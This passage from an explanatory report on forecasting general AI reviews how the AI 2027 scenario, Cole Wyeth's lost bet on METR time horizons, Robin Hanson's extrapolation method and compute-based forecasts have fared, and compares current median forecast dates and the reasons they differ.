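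At 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in May 2028. At 75%, it would happen in December 2027. If both percentages are averages over the whole period since publication, the rise from 65% to 75% also means that recent progress has been faster than 75% of the predicted pace.

The writers graded themselves and decided which predictions were measurable, so outsiders might arrive at a different figure. A pace below 100% is not a serious failure, because the scenario was faster than some of its writers expected. One of them recalled, in a comment on the critical LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, that his median date for general AI was 2027 when they began writing and 2028 when they published. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Many readers took the scenario as a central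 forecast, so they expected faster progress than Lifland did.

### "It looks like I was wrong!"

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wrote that post in 2025 to argue against people who saw METR's chart as evidence for general AI before 2030. In 2026 he added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!" He didn't specify in the note what he was wrong about, and the post makes several claims, some of which have held up better than others.

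His first objection, that the trend line had few data points, was correct, but a forecast can come true even when the evidence for it is thin.

He also argued that the trend, even if it continued, would not lead to general AI by 2030. METR's range for a one-month horizon ran to early 2031, and Wyeth thought that inventing an important new idea takes a person at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD. That suggested human-level AI between the middle of 2030 and 2040. He read the chart correctly, but progress has been faster than its trend predicted. It is still unclear whether he chose the right threshold. One commenter replied that a PhD is a long series of tasks of about a week each, with an adviser's comments in between, so an AI with a one-week horizon might be able to complete one.

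His third objection, the one he felt least sure of, was that putting ordinary language models and reasoning models on one line made a switch between two technologies look like a single trend. Ordinary models seemed to have stopped at tasks of a few minutes, and the later growth came from reasoning models. He has since written that he underestimated how far reasoning models could be scaled up.

The clearest mistake is in the comments rather than in these objections. Wyeth wrote there that progress had been slowing for a couple of years. He also bet Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's writers, that time horizons would level off before they reached eight hours. In a second post, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, he mentioned that he was betting on his prediction and asked whether OpenAI's o3 meant that the trend was continuing. The trend did continue, and he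 conceded the bet after METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was well above eight hours.

Yet he had also said he was radically uncertain about when general AI would arrive. Someone who distrusts a trend because it is based on few data points should think it about as likely to bend upwards as downwards. He needed a separate reason to expect a plateau, and he was wrong about the one he had, which was that progress was already slowing.

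The measurement that settled the bet was uncertain. Three of the four alternative calculations that METR published a few weeks later put Opus 4.6 below eight hours. The outcome isn't in doubt, because Wyeth had by then expected for months to lose, and later models have far exceeded eight hours. But the result of a bet on an exact level of METR's measure can depend on the choice of statistical method.

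Wyeth had said in 2025 that original discoveries by language models would change his mind about general AI, as would METR's trend holding up, to a lesser extent. After losing the bet, he considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he added that METR's measure was not his main reason. A lost bet about an eight-hour horizon is evidence on premise 2, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the trend leads to general AI.

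### Centuries from a straight line

Forecasts of general AI itself have almost no track record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A forecasting method can still be bad enough to reject before its predicted date arrives, and the best-known example is the economist Robin Hanson's method.

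Starting in 2012, Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, and most researchers did not report that progress was speeding up. He then extended the rate in a straight line, so 5% in 20 years meant 400 years for the whole distance, and 10% meant 200. The answers he had collected by 2017 gave 372 years.

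The result depended heavily on who answered. A larger survey in 2016 included similar questions, and the same calculation gave 36 years for all respondents and 142 years for those with at least 20 years in their subfield. Two thirds of the respondents said that progress was accelerating, but the calculation assumes a constant rate. Researchers who were asked directly for a date gave much earlier ones than Hanson's calculation did.

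A deeper problem is that nobody knows what scale researchers have in mind when they say that 5% of a problem is solved, or whether progress on that scale should be extended in a straight line. For example, the quantity from the start of this report doubles every year and matters when it reaches 1,024, after ten years. It passes a tenth of that level after 6.7 years. A forecaster who extends that progress in a straight line will expect it to take 67 years in total, when it needs only 3.3 more.

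Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave an argument that reduces the 372-year figure to absurdity. The 20 years behind the researchers' answers were not 20 years of constant effort. The computing power available to them grew roughly 1,000-fold. If progress continues at the same rate only because inputs go on growing as before, 372 years contain 18.6 such periods, and computing power must grow by

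1,000^18.6 ≈ 10^56

A more careful version separates economic growth from the falling price of computing. If world output grew 3.5% a year for 372 years, it would pay for about 10^5 times as much computing at constant prices. A tenfold fall in price every 7.7 years would add a factor of 10^48, for a combined factor of 10^53. GPT-3, one of the largest models when Shulman's argument appeared, took about 10^23 operations to train, so by this estimate human-level AI would need about 10^76.

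That is vastly more computation than evolution can have used to produce human brains. It is even more than all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power, given the physical minimum of energy for each irreversible step. Since evolution did produce intelligence, doing so can't require that much computation. The researchers' later percentage points must therefore take much less computing power than their early ones.

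The conclusion doesn't follow if something other than computing power is holding AI back. If nobody knows how to build general AI, no amount of computing will help, and the work could take any length of time. Hanson could not easily make this objection, because he had suggested elsewhere that better algorithms come mainly from better hardware. Even if the objection fails, the argument only removes a reason to expect general AI to take centuries. It doesn't give a date. The 36-year answer has a milder form of the same problem, because spending on the largest models was growing far too fast to continue for that long.

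METR and Hanson both extend a constant rate of progress into the future. But METR has a series of measurements that turned out to be roughly straight on the scale it uses. Hanson had only a single number from each person, so he could not see whether earlier progress had been straight on that scale or check the next point.

### Dates from computing power

Some older forecasts compare computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second a brain performs, extended the trend in computing power, and predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used similar reasoning to predict that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

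Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think this method has a surprisingly good record, but the one forecast date that has passed was wrong. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look good because informed opinion has moved towards their dates, which is weaker support than if events had confirmed them.

More elaborate forecasts have also been too slow, as METR's line was, at least in their inputs, the part that can be checked. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain and gave a median date of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with the newer figures his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

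### Where the dates stand

The most recent median forecasts for general AI and related milestones still differ by decades. The last two rows show results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, as reported by Sarma and colleagues.

| Who | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures | Automated coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
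| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records | General AI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | General AI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The Institute's dates assume that general AI will arrive this century, which its panel gives an 80% chance. The experts' median date of 2050 therefore implies roughly a 40% chance of general AI by then (half of 80%), and their median without that assumption would be later.

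Most of these dates have moved earlier over the years. Between two surveys held a year apart, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and their median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moving the same way. But the people behind all three saw the same AI systems released, so the shifts are far from independent.

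Opinion became more pessimistic for a time in 2025, and the measured trend does little to explain why. Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend but that the public considered it a flop. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising quickly all along, but between his two comments Opus 4.5 had made agents useful to a great many programmers.

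Some forecasts changed for reasons that had even less to do with AI itself. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in late 2025, its dates for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The forecasters attributed more of that change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence. Lifland's median was then mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. Within months he moved his median two years earlier. That shift is well within his own range, so readers who follow only the median will give it more significance than he does.

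At about the same time, Ryan Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, according to Redwood Research. He describes such guesses as unstable.

### Definitions or beliefs?

Some of the gaps in the table come mostly from differences in definition. The same researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task 69 years before labour is fully automated, which also requires employers to use the machines. Metaculus forecasters put general AI four years after weakly general AI, mainly because general AI is defined by harder requirements. Even when the definition stays the same, rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

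Definitions may also explain why Metaculus' date for weakly general AI moved later between 2025 and 2026 while benchmark scores rose quickly. In earlier years the site's dates had gone from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. The question depends on its own set of tests, which somebody has to run, and better scores on software tasks don't mean that a system has passed them. Dates also move later when forecasters give the event the same chance every month, because their median stays the same distance ahead and each month without the event makes the date a month later.

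Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same definition of an automated coder and built the same model, but their median forecasts are two years apart because their beliefs led them to put different numbers into it. Sarma and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement more generally, among people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

The 20-year gap between Lifland's date and that of the Institute's experts is harder to divide between differences in definition and differences in belief. Some of it must come from the definitions, because an automated coder is much less than general AI. In late 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, which goes well beyond the Institute's definition of general AI, would follow an automated coder within three years. If he is right, the definitions account for about three years of the gap and differences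 in belief for the other 17. Someone who thinks that management or research judgment will lag far behind coding will attribute much more of the gap to the definitions. How much the two forecasts disagree therefore depends on whether progress in software carries over to everything else, which is premise 3.

The experts' low forecast for the 80% horizon shows that they also expected a slower trend than the one METR has measured. Whether this is a reason to change their date depends on how they chose it. If an expert got 2050 by extending a trend line, and the line rises twice as fast as expected, the 24 years from 2026 become 12 and the date becomes 2038. But if the expert chose 2050 because of doubts about what the line measures, a faster line is no reason to change the date.
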